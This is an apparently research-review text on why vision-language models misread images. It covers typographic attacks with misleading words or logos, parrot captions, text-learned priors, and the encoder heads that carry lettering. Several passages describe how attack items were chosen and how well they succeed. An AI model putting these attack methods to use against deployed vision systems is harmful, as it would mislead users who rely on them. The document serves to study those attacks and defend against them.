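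The researchers tested reading separately, with pictures of single words on plain backgrounds. The match between these pictures and the typed words was strongest in models trained only on images with text and weakest in models trained on images without text. But training on captions that repeated more of the words in the images did not always improve reading. Lin and colleagues suggest that this is because captions made up mostly of repeated words tend to be short.

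The same trade-off appeared in BLIP, a model that can write captions and answer questions. Trained on 3 million image-caption pairs with text in every image, it answered 19.1% of questions about writing in photographs correctly, compared with 15.4% when trained on a random sample. Its accuracy on general questions fell from 71.1% to 68.9%. So caption data can affect how well a text-generating model learns to read, at least in one fairly small model from before the current generation.

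Maini and colleagues estimated how each kind of image-caption pair affects accuracy by adding more of that kind to a base of 180,000 pairs and testing the resulting model on ten ImageNet classes. Pairs whose caption matched only the text in the image lowered accuracy about as much as pairs with the wrong caption. Pairs whose caption matched the picture itself raised accuracy, whether or not the image also contained text. This fits the invented batch, where the model learned almost nothing about harbours from the book cover.

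However, these studies measured accuracy on ordinary pictures, with no misleading words added, so they did not test whether a false word would mislead the models.

### Removing text before training

*Less is More* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested how CLIP models respond to misleading words written on images. The researchers, working at Apple, started with 1.1 billion image-caption pairs, about 40% of which had text in the image, and trained the same CLIP architecture on four versions of this data. Each model trained for the same number of steps and processed about 11 billion samples, counting repeats. To try to mislead the models, the researchers labeled each of 50,000 ImageNet pictures with the written name of a class that CLIP tends to confuse with the right one.

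| Training data | Pairs (billions) | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Accuracy with misleading word (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 1.1 | 68.66 | 35.73 |
| Random sample | 0.7 | 68.18 | 35.72 |
| Images with text removed from the data | 0.7 | 70.77 | 68.78 |
| Text in the images blurred | 1.1 | 68.34 | 45.78 |

The random sample is the right comparison for the third row because it has the same number of pairs. Misleading words lowered accuracy by 32 points for the model trained on the random sample, but by only 2 points for the model trained on images without text. Results were similar with a larger architecture, where accuracy under attack was 74.55% after training on images without text and 40.94% after training on the random sample. This is the clearest evidence that the training images cause the weakness, because the researchers changed the training pairs but kept the model, the number of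 pairs and the length of training the same.

The experiment does not isolate the effect of the captions, because removing an image also removes its caption. The model trained without images containing text may also have resisted the written words because it never learned to read them. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their method may cause the model to lose this ability.

The blurred version did less well than one might expect, given that the blurred words were unreadable. A likely reason is that the text detector misses some words. If it finds only one of two words on a poster, removing the image removes both, but blurring leaves the other legible.

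### One architecture, many training sets

Westerhoff and colleagues used SCAM, the collection of objects photographed beside sticky notes, to test ten versions of one CLIP architecture that differed in their training data. With the handwritten words visible, the version trained on pairs whose captions name ImageNet classes scored 91.82%. A version trained on pairs with high CLIP scores reached 71.15%, and one trained on LAION-2B reached 69.16%.

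The LAION-2B model was trained for much longer than the other two, so it needs to be considered separately. Seven of the ten versions are closely comparable because they all come from DataComp's pool of 1.28 billion pairs and each processed 1.28 billion samples in training. The table combines Gadre and colleagues' figures for each version's size and ImageNet accuracy with Westerhoff and colleagues' SCAM results.

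| Pairs kept from the pool | Pairs (millions) | ImageNet (%) | SCAM, note covered (%) | SCAM, handwritten word (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captions naming ImageNet classes | 317 | 56.1 | 98.36 | 91.82 |
| Images resembling ImageNet pictures | 293 | 57.2 | 98.45 | 90.96 |
| Basic rules on language, length and size | 298 | 51.6 | 98.62 | 90.09 |
| All pairs | 1,280 | 45.9 | 98.02 | 88.72 |
| High CLIP score and resembling ImageNet | 140 | 63.1 | 98.19 | 80.10 |
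| LAION's rule (CLIP score above 0.28, English) | 130 | 55.3 | 97.59 | 79.24 |
| Top 30% by CLIP score | 384 | 57.8 | 98.54 | 71.15 |

The three models trained on data filtered by CLIP score were the most easily misled. The worst model got about 335 of the 1,162 photographs wrong, compared with about 95 for the best.

Neither data volume nor general accuracy explains this. The training sets in the first and last rows are similar in size, and the model trained on the largest set did well. All seven models recognised about 98% of the objects with the notes covered, and their ImageNet and SCAM rankings differ, with the best ImageNet model in the middle on SCAM. Each row is a single training run, so small differences mean little, but a gap of 20 points is unlikely to be noise.

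Lin and colleagues' test with words on plain backgrounds gives some evidence against the explanation that the models in the upper rows were hard to mislead because they could barely read. The average similarity between the picture of a word and the typed word was 0.338 for the model trained on the whole pool and 0.317 for OpenAI's CLIP. Similarities from different models are not strictly comparable, but the first model evidently responds to writing, and it still named 88.72% of the SCAM objects correctly. A model's ability to recognise a word may be partly separate from its tendency to be misled by it.

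Longer training makes a large difference. Applying the recipe in the fifth row to a pool ten times larger, with about ten times as much training, produced a model with the same architecture that scored 68.39% instead of 80.10%. The LAION-2B model processed about 34 billion samples during training, about 27 times as many as the models in the table, so its score of 69.16% is not due only to the choice of captions.

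The weakness can develop without filtering by CLIP score. With a larger architecture and about 13 billion training samples, a model trained on the unfiltered pool scored only 74.68%. The top-30% rule lowered this to 57.62%, but LAION's rule, which keeps even fewer pairs, made almost no difference (74.94%). OpenAI's own model with the architecture in the table scored lowest of all the versions tested, at 39.71%. As *The Benefits of Balance* (2024) explains, OpenAI had selected its data with a list of keywords. It seems that ordinary web captions can teach a model to follow written words and that filtering by CLIP score can make the problem worse, though the size of the effect does not depend simply on how many pairs the filter removes.

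Model rankings also depend on the test. In Cao and colleagues' attack, which had a thousand possible classes, OpenAI's model scored 31.65% and a LAION model with the same architecture scored 29.35%. The LAION model did not have the large advantage it had on SCAM.

### Words and logos that do not name the answer

Matching letters explain why the word "taxi" in an image raises the score for the class "taxi". Qraitem, Teterwak and colleagues (2025), in *Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models*, looked for other text and graphics from the web that might have a similar effect. They extracted 87,000 items from Conceptual 12M, left out any text that exactly matched a class name, and pasted the rest onto photographs of faces, aircraft and different countries. For each class, they selected the items that most often made a model assign pictures from other classes to it, then tested those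 items on new pictures.

Some of the best items were misspellings, such as "senors" for the class "senior" and "J^P^N" for "Japan". Others were related words, such as "Retirement" for "senior". Logos without any writing also worked, though less well than text. Brown logos and animal symbols shifted predictions for faces towards "brown hair", and red and white designs shifted predictions for pictures towards "Japan". Success rates reached about 90% for single items and nearly 100% for some combinations of text and graphics.

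To make sure that the items were not simply hiding something important, the researchers covered the same spot with a blank patch and counted only pictures that the model still classified correctly. But their success rates are for the best of many thousands of candidates, so a random logo would succeed far less often.

They attribute these effects to associations in web data, where brand names and logos are common. This is plausible for "Retirement", which presumably appears with pictures of older people. But they did not check how often each item appears with each class in the training data. A red and white design may also work just because it looks like the Japanese flag. The attacks were only slightly less successful against a model trained on DataComp's filtered data than against one trained on LAION data. That fits the SCAM results, since DataComp's recommended filter also uses the CLIP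 score.

### From the encoder to the VLM

Westerhoff and colleagues tested whether a better encoder helps a VLM, as it should if the VLM inherits its encoder's weakness. LLaVA usually uses the OpenAI encoder that lost 65 points on SCAM. They trained a new LLaVA with an encoder that had lost only 25 points, and kept the language backbone, tuning data and training procedure the same. The new LLaVA was no better on SCAM and did worse on other benchmarks.

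This was a single, preliminary experiment, and the new encoder may have been a poor fit for a procedure designed around the old one. Still, the evidence about captions from CLIP-type models cannot be assumed to apply to VLMs. LLaVA may learn to rely on written words again during its later training, or its backbone may give them extra weight whichever encoder it uses. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of typographic attacks on household robots, notes that robot models such as OpenVLA have moved from CLIP to newer SigLIP encoders, which are also vulnerable to these attacks.

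Parrot captions also don't explain how a model learned that Adidas shoes have three stripes. A caption that repeats the word "Adidas" doesn't give the number of stripes. If the invented batch is a fair guide, pairing that caption with a photograph that shows the name mainly teaches the model to read the name and teaches it little about what the shoe looks like. A photograph in which the name is missing or illegible would teach the link between "Adidas" and three stripes better, because the model would have to use the stripes to find the right caption. None of these training experiments tested for facts of this kind.

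If parrot captions taught models to more readily apply a fact they already know when they read the name in the picture, a printed name should do more harm than a typed one. In Vo and colleagues' experiments, the two did about equal harm. Learning from parrot captions is therefore a good explanation for why CLIP calls the clock a taxi, but a much weaker one for why models miscount the stripes.

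## What can a model learn about pictures from text alone?

Captions that repeat the words in an image can teach a model to read, but they don't give the number of stripes on an Adidas shoe. Vo and colleagues propose that the language backbone learned such numbers from written text. This explains the miscounted stripes only if text can teach a model how things look and the wrong answers come from facts learned this way. There is good evidence that text can teach such facts, but much less evidence that it caused these errors.

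### Visual knowledge before any pictures

Vo and colleagues write that language models memorise visual facts from a text-only corpus, citing Sharma, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024). *A Vision Check-up for Language Models* tested versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that accept only text. The researchers asked each model to write a program that draws a given thing, then ran the program and judged the picture. The drawings requested ranged from simple shapes to 1,000 kinds of object and 1,000 scenes, such as a chef beside a counter with jars.

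The models drew many recognisable scenes, with several objects in sensible positions. They did worse with textures, exact shapes and the places where objects touch, and had trouble drawing digits. Sharma and colleagues also trained a vision model on 1.3 million images made from these drawings. A simple classifier built on its features reached 36.2% accuracy on ImageNet photographs, compared with 4.4% for an untrained model and 55.6% for one trained on real photographs.

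Recognition was much harder. People drew objects and scenes. The language models received each drawing as code and chose its subject from five options. GPT-4 was right for 23.4% of objects and 21.2% of scenes, while random guessing would give 20%. The best result was 38.0%, for GPT-3.5 on scenes. The drawings the models failed to recognise tended to show their subjects in an unusual way.

Text, including computer code, can therefore teach a model a lot about what things usually look like. But these studies tested drawing and recognition, so they only indirectly support the claim that models remember counts, such as the number of stripes on a flag. The study by Wen and colleagues is more relevant, because in it a VLM learned people's favourite numbers from text and recalled them when shown a photograph.

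In *Learning to See Before Seeing*, Han, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained 16 language models of the same size, each on 30 billion tokens from a single source, such as code, literature or an encyclopedia. They then gave every model the same vision encoder and the same training on images, so any consistent difference in how well the finished VLMs handled pictures should come from the text.

The source of the text did matter. On a group of tests that includes counting and spatial questions, the best models had learned from code, mathematics and academic writing, or from texts about art and food. The result for code is surprising because an automatic classifier found descriptions of visible things in only 3.7% of the code passages, compared with 33.5% of the literary ones. Training on code presumably improves the reasoning that visual questions require, rather than supplying facts about appearance.

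A second set of experiments fits this interpretation. When Han and colleagues varied the share of text that describes the visual world, a small amount helped and more made little difference. Adding reasoning text kept helping until it made up about 75% of the mixture. But average accuracy ranged only from 30.7% to 32.7% across the mixtures in their main search, and small differences between single training runs could be chance.

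These experiments show that text affects what a VLM can do with pictures, but they measured ordinary accuracy. Han and colleagues left open whether knowledge from text also leads to biased answers. Running their 16 models on VLMBias would be a good way to find out. If the model trained on an encyclopedia gave the usual number of stripes for altered flags more often than the model trained on code, the extra errors would have to come from text, because both models had identical training on images.

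### What people leave out

People seldom write down what everyone can see, a tendency called reporting bias, so text is an odd source for ordinary facts about appearance. *The World of an Octopus* (Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues, 2021) points out that "green banana" is more than four times as common as "yellow banana" in Google's collection of scanned books. Most bananas are yellow, so writers mention the colour when it is something else. *Visualizing the Obvious* (2022) gives a similar example, with 687 printed uses of "white ambulance", 1,725 of "old ambulance" and none of "loud ambulance".

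Paik and colleagues asked people for the usual colours of 521 objects and compared their answers with the books. A colour word came before 20.3% of mentions of objects that can be any colour, such as shirts, but only 5.6% of mentions of objects with one typical colour, such as carrots. Choosing the colour most often written before an object gave the right answer for 43.9% of the single-colour objects. RoBERTa, the best text-only model they tested on these objects, did no better, at 42.9%.

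People probably mention how many legs a dog has mainly when one is missing, because four legs are as obvious as a banana's colour. A model that merely copied the frequencies in its text might therefore expect three legs, but VLMs expect four. This could be a serious problem for the text-corpus explanation.

Larger language models do more than copy these frequencies. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) repeated the colour test with text-only models of several sizes, giving each five solved examples in the prompt. The table shows their accuracy on the single-colour objects.

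| Model | Parameters (billions) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 Ada | about 0.35 | 19.7 |
| GPT-3 Babbage | about 1.3 | 32.3 |
| GPT-3 Curie | about 6.7 | 53.5 |
| GPT-3 Davinci | about 175 | 82.3 |
| PaLM 8B | 8 | 53.0 |
| PaLM 62B | 62 | 73.2 |
| PaLM 540B | 540 | 80.8 |

The largest models were nearly twice as accurate as predictions from word counts. They may have learned from longer passages, which counts of neighbouring words miss, or from phrases such as "most bananas". Without solved examples, GPT-3 Davinci still scored 71.2%, but PaLM 540B scored only 53.0%. Reporting bias therefore makes text a poor source of obvious facts for small models, but a large enough backbone can still learn many of them.

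Some visual facts also escape reporting bias. Encyclopedias give the number of stripes on the US flag because few people could tell it from a glance, and chess manuals explain how many pieces each player has. In VLMBias, adding a name did the most harm for pictures of flags and chessboards. This would fit with the name bringing up a fact that writers often state beside it, but the larger numbers on flags and chessboards could also explain it.

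### Captions rarely count

Reporting bias affects captions too. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) attribute it to how people communicate. To write "six cats" instead of "a group of cats", the writer has to count, and most readers do not need the exact number.

To estimate how often captions teach counting, the researchers searched several training sets for counting words, then checked 100 matches from each by hand to see whether the words described the number of things visible in the image.

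| Training data | Captions or texts with a counting word (%) | Estimated share that really count something visible (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B (web captions) | 8.8 | 1.7 |
| COCO (captions written by hired annotators) | 10.8 | 10.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5 training set | 12.4 | 6.0 |
| Molmo training set | 28.8 | 16.8 |

Captions are therefore unlikely to state that a brand's logo has three stripes, so plain text is a more plausible source for the number. But 1.7% of two billion captions is still about 34 million, so captions could supply some counts.

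The lack of counting in captions could cause biased answers in another way. A model trained on few examples that match numbers to pictures will count badly, and may then give a number it learned in training instead. Kamath and colleagues found that open models scored on average 54 points below people on tests of counting, spatial relations, negation and the order of events, and that models trained on more data did not acquire these skills by default. If models give learned numbers because they were poorly trained to count, part of the cause is what captions omit, regardless of where the models learned those numbers.

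### Yellow and green bananas

Malik and Johansson (2022), in *Controlling for Stereotypes in Multimodal Language Model Evaluation*, tested whether remembered colours override visible ones. For each of 109 objects with a well-known colour, such as bananas and tomatoes, they found one photograph in the usual colour and one in another. Three early models that combine text and images had to complete a sentence such as "The color of this tomato is ...". The researchers also ran the test with a completely black image.

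| Model | Usual colour in photo: correct (%) | Unusual colour in photo: correct (%) | Unusual colour: same answer as for the usual photo (%) | Black image: usual colour given (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisualBERT | 23 | 8 | 50 | 28 |
| LXMERT | 72 | 11 | 76 | 69 |
| FLAVA | 74 | 69 | 6 | 8 |

On ordinary photographs, LXMERT and FLAVA look equally good. When shown the green banana, LXMERT mostly gives the usual colour, while FLAVA gives the colour in the picture. With the black image, FLAVA answered "black" 92% of the time, whereas LXMERT named the usual colour almost as often as it had with a photograph of the object. A model can therefore learn from both text and images without developing a strong bias. The two models differ in both design and training, so the test cannot show which made FLAVA more responsive to the picture.

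LXMERT probably learned many of its colours from images and their captions, even though it could name them when shown only a black image. It gave the usual colour for 69% of the black images, while VisualBERT did so for only 28%, close to the 25% that always naming the most common colour would achieve. Malik and Johansson note that VisualBERT mostly sticks to the predictions of BERT, the equivalent text-only model. LXMERT's score is also well above what text-only models of that generation achieved on the colours collected by Paik and colleagues.

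### Measuring a prior without the image

*When Words Speak Louder Than Images* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) quantifies the test without an image, using captions with a missing word. Given "Some women are playing __ on the beach", a model may guess "volleyball", but in the photograph the women are playing soccer and the men are playing volleyball.

The researchers first run the VLM on the caption without the image and record its guess. They then compare the probability of that guess with the probability of the correct word:

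p_ling = P(guess) / (P(guess) + P(correct word))

Both probabilities come from the run without the image. Suppose the model gives "volleyball" a probability of 0.60 and "soccer" 0.05. The linguistic prior, p_ling, is then 0.60 / 0.65, or 0.92. A value near 1 means that, without the image, the model gives a wrong word a much higher probability than the correct one. If its guess is correct, the formula gives exactly 0.5.

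Fang and colleagues then tested whether this score predicts mistakes when the image is present. For each of five VLMs, they ran a logistic regression on 2,839 captions to estimate how the score and a second factor, coverage, change the odds of a correct answer. Coverage is the share of the relevant visual details that the caption already mentions. If five details in a picture help identify the missing word and the caption includes four of them, coverage is 0.8.

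| Model | Coefficient for linguistic prior | Coefficient for coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | −1.740 | 1.409 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −1.910 | 2.209 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | −1.609 | 0.080 |
| LLaVA-OneVision 1.5 4B | −3.012 | 1.165 |
| LLaVA-OneVision 1.5 8B | −3.713 | 1.082 |

A stronger prior was associated with lower accuracy in all five models, and more coverage with higher accuracy in every model except Qwen, where the coefficient was not statistically significant. If the prior entered the regression on its original scale, raising it from 0.5 to 1 would multiply the odds of a correct answer by e^(−1.740 × 0.5), or about 0.42, for the smaller Gemma model and by about 0.16 for the larger OneVision model.

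The effect looks smaller when the model has clearly recognized what the picture shows. One comparison included only captions for which the model had correctly answered several yes-or-no questions about the scene. Accuracy was 1.8 to 7.8 percentage points lower when the prior was at least 0.99 than when it was below that, but it was still about 90% or higher.

The regression alone does not show that the prior causes mistakes, since the captions with the strongest priors may also belong to the most unusual pictures. Fang and colleagues therefore reworded captions while keeping the image and the visual details the same. In one example, a girl is smelling a mushroom that a woman is "holding up to her __". The correct word is "face", but the model answered "nose". The prior for "nose" was 0.9981, which means that without the image the model rated it about 525 times as likely as "face".

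With the wording "holding in front of her __", the score for "nose" fell to 0.1481, and the model with the image correctly answered "face". (The score could fall below 0.5 because the researchers kept tracking the original wrong word, which was no longer the model's top-scoring word.) The wording of a question can evidently determine whether a model answers correctly about the same picture. Because the researchers selected rewordings that weakened the prior, the examples don't show how often this happens. A new wording may also make the correct word fit the sentence better, and that effect is hard to separate from a weaker prior.

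### Why removing the image does not isolate the text corpus

Fang and colleagues describe the linguistic prior as the origin of language bias. The error may begin there when the model answers, but this does not show where the model learned to expect the wrong word. Removing the image does not change the model's weights, which in a finished VLM have often been trained on image data as well as plain text. The model could have learned to expect volleyball on a beach from novels or from captioned holiday photographs. LXMERT's answers to the black images are probably an example of this.

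Fang and colleagues suggest in their discussion that bias may partly come from statistical associations in large image-text datasets. In their examples of rewording, they name Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model without vision, but in their table of results they list the VLM Qwen2.5-VL 7B. The difference matters for tracing where the bias comes from, because only a backbone that has not yet trained on images could give a prior learned from text alone.

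A better test would therefore run the same question through the backbone twice, once before any training on images and once as part of the finished VLM. Suppose the original backbone gives "3" a 70% chance as the number of stripes in the Adidas logo, and the finished model gives it 95%. Text alone would have created the expectation, and later training would have strengthened it. If the original backbone had no preference among the numbers, the expectation must have come from later training. This comparison requires access to both versions, so outsiders can run it only on some open models.

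Even then, an answer without an image may be only a guess. Han and colleagues sent a range of chatbots two multiple-choice questions about pictures without attaching the pictures. Most answered anyway, and Claude Opus 4.1 described a street with buildings and trees. One question offered a striped wall, an arm, a triangle and a building, and the chatbots' choices included all four. This evidence is only anecdotal because it comes from two questions, but it suggests repeating a question in several wordings before treating the answer as a stored belief.

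### Does an excess of text make models trust text?

The text corpus might also cause bias without supplying any particular fact. A model trained mostly on text might learn to rely more on words than on pictures in general. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025) argue this in *Words or Vision*, based on tests of ten VLMs on 5,500 questions about photographs, documents, mathematics and websites.

Each question came with an image and one of three kinds of typed text. Matched text contained enough correct information to answer the question without the image. Corrupted text pointed to a wrong answer, and irrelevant text was usually a Wikipedia passage on another subject. The prompt warned the models that the text might contain errors.

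To measure which source a model followed, the researchers also asked each question with the image alone and with the text alone. They then took the questions on which those two answers differed and calculated:

text preference ratio = share following the text / (share following the text + share following the image)

The table shows results for everyday photographs with corrupted text.

| Model | Accuracy, image only (%) | Accuracy with corrupted text (%) | Text preference ratio (%) |
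|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 66.88 | 68.17 | 9.58 |
| GPT-4o | 78.39 | 70.75 | 27.09 |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.82 | 51.55 | 52.42 |
| Claude Haiku | 50.08 | 25.54 | 82.70 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 85.51 | 50.79 | 29.22 |
| Molmo 7B | 76.33 | 49.29 | 59.40 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 79.45 | 28.69 | 85.52 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 34B | 82.96 | 42.87 | 67.56 |

The corrupted text lowered LLaVA-NeXT 7B's accuracy by more than 50 points. Irrelevant text left it almost unchanged, at 79.43%, and matched text raised it to 92.32%, so the text's content mattered, not just its presence. Models also relied more on the text when their confidence was high on the text and low on the image, as in the tests with "REAL" and "FAKE". In another model, Phi-3.5, putting the text before the image strengthened the bias toward text.

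Deng and colleagues offer a mathematical reason for this trust in text. Suppose that a model trains on N samples of pure text and M samples that combine text and images, and that what suits one kind of data does not fully suit the other. Let ε stand for the cost of this mismatch. Their upper limits on the model's expected error then include these terms:

- For pure text: M / (N + M) × ε
- For text with images: N / (N + M) × ε

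With 99 text-only samples for every sample with an image, the term is 0.01ε for text alone and 0.99ε for text with images. Because the model is fitted mostly to text, it may handle images less well and rely on text when the two disagree.

This is a reasonable hypothesis, but the mathematics does not prove it. A higher upper limit on the error does not mean the error itself is higher, and a model that handles images badly need not make mistakes in favour of the text. The derivation also treats training as a single process using both kinds of data, whereas many developers train the backbone on text first and add images later.

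The researchers' own results give another reason for doubt. They point out that most VLMs rely heavily on language models trained on text, yet their ten models had text preference ratios from about 10% to 86% on the same questions. Further training on only 1,000 examples, some with misleading text, raised LLaVA-NeXT 7B's accuracy with corrupted text from 28.69% to 71.25%. So few examples hardly change the balance of text and images in the training data. An excess of text may make a model more likely to rely on words, but later training evidently has a large influence on whether it does.

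The corrupted text in these tests also gives a wrong answer, as the note with the word "taxi" does. A general tendency to rely on text cannot explain why a model answers "3" for an unlabelled shoe with four stripes, because the picture contains no words.

### The argument from model size

If the bias comes from text, larger language models might be more biased because they store more facts. Vo and colleagues found that larger open models were more biased than smaller ones, but in CounterCount, Alzahrani and colleagues mostly found the reverse.

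Other comparisons are inconclusive. Deng and colleagues found that the text preference ratio for corrupted text fell from 85.52% to 74.43% and then 67.56% as the LLaVA-NeXT models grew from 7 to 13 to 34 billion parameters. That fits CounterCount better, although following a false statement in the prompt differs from relying on memory.

These mixed results are unsurprising. A larger backbone may recall the usual number more strongly, as the colour tests with GPT-3 and PaLM suggest, which would increase the bias, but it may also use the visual evidence better. Better use of the image should reduce the bias when the altered feature is easy to see, but the stronger memory may matter more when the feature is hard to see.

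Even if bias consistently increased with model size, that would not show that the text corpus is the source. A larger model can also retain more from its captions, and models of different sizes in the same family may differ in their encoders or in how long they trained on images. For size to be useful evidence, researchers would have to enlarge the backbone while keeping the encoder and all the training data the same, then compare what each backbone had learned before and after it trained on images.

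### Tracing a fact to its source

None of these studies traces a VLM's wrong count to particular training documents. Vo and colleagues rely on the earlier evidence that text can teach visual facts and on the effect of adding a subject's name. To show that the answer of three stripes came from text, researchers would need to examine or change the training data.

The simplest approach is to search the training data of a model that makes it public. Researchers could count how many documents mention Adidas and three stripes together, and how many captioned images show the logo. They could then check whether the bias is stronger for subjects whose usual number appears more often in text, after allowing for how often the subjects appear in images. They would need to check automatic matches by hand, since Kamath and colleagues found that only about a fifth of the matches for counting words in LAION-2B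 were used to count something visible. The search would also give only a correlation, because famous brands are common in both text and pictures.

Influence estimates try to get closer to a cause. They approximate how a model's answer would change if a particular document had counted for slightly more in training. In a standard version, the influence of document z on an answer a is roughly:

influence(z, a) ≈ g(a)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z)

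Here g(z) is the direction in which the model's weights would move to make the document more likely, and g(a) is the same for the answer. H describes how sharply the training loss curves as the weights change. The influence is positive if making the document more likely also makes the answer more likely. For the four-striped shoe, it would be best to trace the model's preference for "3" over "4". Researchers could add up the influence of all plain-text documents and compare it with that of all captioned images.

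This calculation is only approximate for large neural networks, and H is too large to compute exactly. Widely known facts are also hard to trace, because thousands of documents may each contribute a little while none stands out. Measuring the influence of groups of documents is therefore more informative than listing the most influential individual documents.

Researchers could get more direct evidence by training two language models on different text, attaching the same encoder to each, giving both the same training on images and comparing their bias rates. Han and colleagues have already built models this way, but their text sources differ in many respects. A lower bias rate after training on code could therefore mean that the model never learned the fact, or that it became better at counting. Two language models that differed only in the relevant facts would avoid this problem.

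The strongest test is to remove the facts from the training data and train again. One model would keep all its data, a second would train without the passages that give the number of stripes on Adidas shoes, a third would train on pictures in which the stripes were hidden, and a fourth would have both changes. Hiding the stripes is better than deleting the pictures because the model still has to recognise the shoe. If removing the passages greatly lowered the bias rate and hiding the stripes did not, the model would have learned the number mainly from text. If only the combination lowered it, either source alone would have been enough to teach the model the number.

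Removing every trace of a fact from a text corpus is difficult. The larger models in the colour tests correctly identified bananas as yellow even though "yellow banana" is the rarer phrase, so deleting the obvious sentences about Adidas might leave enough indirect evidence for a model to learn the number of stripes. The experiment with invented brands avoids this problem because no existing document mentions those brands.

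Retraining also takes a lot of computing, though it can be done. Han and colleagues trained two language models with 7 billion parameters each, using 128 graphics processors for about 32 days per model, or roughly 98,000 processor-hours. Their whole study took 500,000 processor-hours. Most of their other models had 3 billion parameters and trained on a small fraction as much text, so a first test could take much less computing. The main weakness of such a test would be that small models may not absorb facts from text the way the largest ones do.

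## Where inside the model does the written word win?

A model that labels a clock as a taxi and a model that counts four stripes as three may be failing in different places. In the first case, the vision encoder might produce vectors that represent the word instead of the clock, so the language backbone gets no usable information about the clock. In the second, the encoder might pass on information about all four stripes, but the backbone might still answer "3" because it memorized that number in training. Researchers can test this in open models by reading or altering the vectors at each stage. Where the failure occurs also affects which training data could be responsible.

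### The parts of the encoder that carry lettering

In an early study, *Disentangling Visual and Written Concepts in CLIP* (2022), Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau learned a projection, a matrix that multiplies CLIP's vectors, to separate the information CLIP gets from writing in a picture from the information it gets from the rest of the picture. They also made 180 pictures of objects with misleading sticky notes, which later studies use as a test. They showed that written and visual information can be separated, but did not identify which parts of the network process the writing.

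*Dyslexify* (Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) traced CLIP's reading of words in images to particular attention heads. CLIP's usual image encoder processes an image in a stack of layers, each with several heads. A head lets one vector take in a weighted average of the others' contents. Besides the vectors for the image patches, the encoder has an extra one, the class token, which gathers information layer by layer. Its final state becomes the image vector that CLIP compares with the labels, so a written word can change CLIP's answer only if information about it reaches the class token.

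The researchers first trained simple classifiers to identify either the object or the added word from the class token after each layer. The object gradually became easier to identify from layer to layer. The word was hard to identify in the first half of the network, then became much easier within a few layers. By the last layer, the classifiers identified it more than 99% of the time in every encoder tested.

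To find the heads responsible, Hufe and colleagues added text at the bottom of 10,000 photographs and gave each head a score:

T = sum over all photographs of (attention to patches with text / attention to all patches)

Both amounts are the weights that the head gives to patches when it updates the class token. They then built up a set of heads to switch off:

1. Rank all heads by T and start with the highest.
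2. Set what the head adds to the class token to zero, but leave its effect on the patches alone.
3. Keep the head off if this raises accuracy on pictures with misleading words. Otherwise, switch it back on.
4. Stop when accuracy on ordinary pictures would fall by a full percentage point, or when ten heads in a row have not helped.

The table shows results for five encoders of increasing size on photographs from 100 ImageNet classes. The last column shows results for a different defence, in which software finds and blurs the text before the encoder receives the picture.

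| Encoder | Heads switched off | No added word (%) | Misleading word (%) | Misleading word, heads off (%) | Misleading word, blurred (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 8 of 144 | 74.36 | 46.94 | 66.84 | 68.52 |
| ViT-L | 29 of 288 | 79.76 | 51.90 | 72.22 | 75.12 |
| ViT-H | 24 of 384 | 83.74 | 54.08 | 75.34 | 79.98 |
| ViT-G | 29 of 480 | 83.24 | 46.70 | 68.76 | 79.56 |
| ViT-bigG | 26 of 576 | 85.06 | 61.90 | 78.64 | 80.84 |

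Blurring is a useful comparison because it removes the legible word but leaves the same part of the object covered. Switching off a tenth of the heads or fewer gave 67% to 92% of the gain from blurring, so most of the word's influence on CLIP's answer passes through a small part of the encoder. Switching off the same heads also raised accuracy by 9 to 31 points on the sticky-note pictures from 2022, whose words had not been used to choose the heads.

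This mainly reduced the encoders' ability to read. Accuracy on ordinary pictures changed by less than one percentage point in most tests, and the largest loss was 1.74 points, in a test of identifying aircraft types. But accuracy at recognising single words fell by 8 to 30 points. The smallest encoder dropped from 55.53% to 25.03% when it had to pick the word from a short list.

The highest-scoring head in the smallest encoder also gave more weight to the patches of some ordinary photographs, which turned out to contain incidental text such as watermarks and copyright tags. The head had evidently learned to respond to writing as it occurs on the web. This fits the evidence that CLIP learns to read from captions that repeat the words in an image.

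### Lettering or meaning?

A head that attends to a note does not necessarily pass on the word. It might pass on only that the note is yellow. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, therefore combined how much a head attends to a patch with what it takes from it. They chose random directions in the space of each head's output, and for each direction calculated a score for every patch j:

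score of patch j = A_j × (V_j − F)

Here A_j is the attention weight of patch j, V_j is how strongly the patch's content points in the chosen direction, and F is the attention-weighted average of V over everything the head attends to. A positive score means more attention to this patch would strengthen the head's output in that direction.

Take an invented picture with four patches and a head that gives no weight to the class token:

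| Patch | A | V | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lettering | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.160 |
| Clock face | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.024 |
| Wall | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.116 |
| Table | 0.1 | 0.0 | −0.068 |

F is 0.68. The method counts negative scores as zero and averages the rest separately for patches with and without text, which gives 0.160 and 0.008. The text's share is 0.160 / 0.168, or about 95%, so in this direction the head mostly carries information from the lettering. Averaging over many directions and 1,280 images gives each head its final score. The search covered only the last fifth of the layers and, by default, selected heads more than one standard deviation above their layer's mean. It required no training and took less than a minute even for the largest encoder.

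On RTA-100, an earlier collection of 1,000 pictures with misleading words, the ViT-H encoder scored 53.4%. Switching off 4 heads raised the score to 66.5%, switching off 15 raised it to 76.3%, and switching off 24 gave 75.9%. Four heads therefore accounted for more than half of the gain, and switching off more than about 15 brought no further gain.

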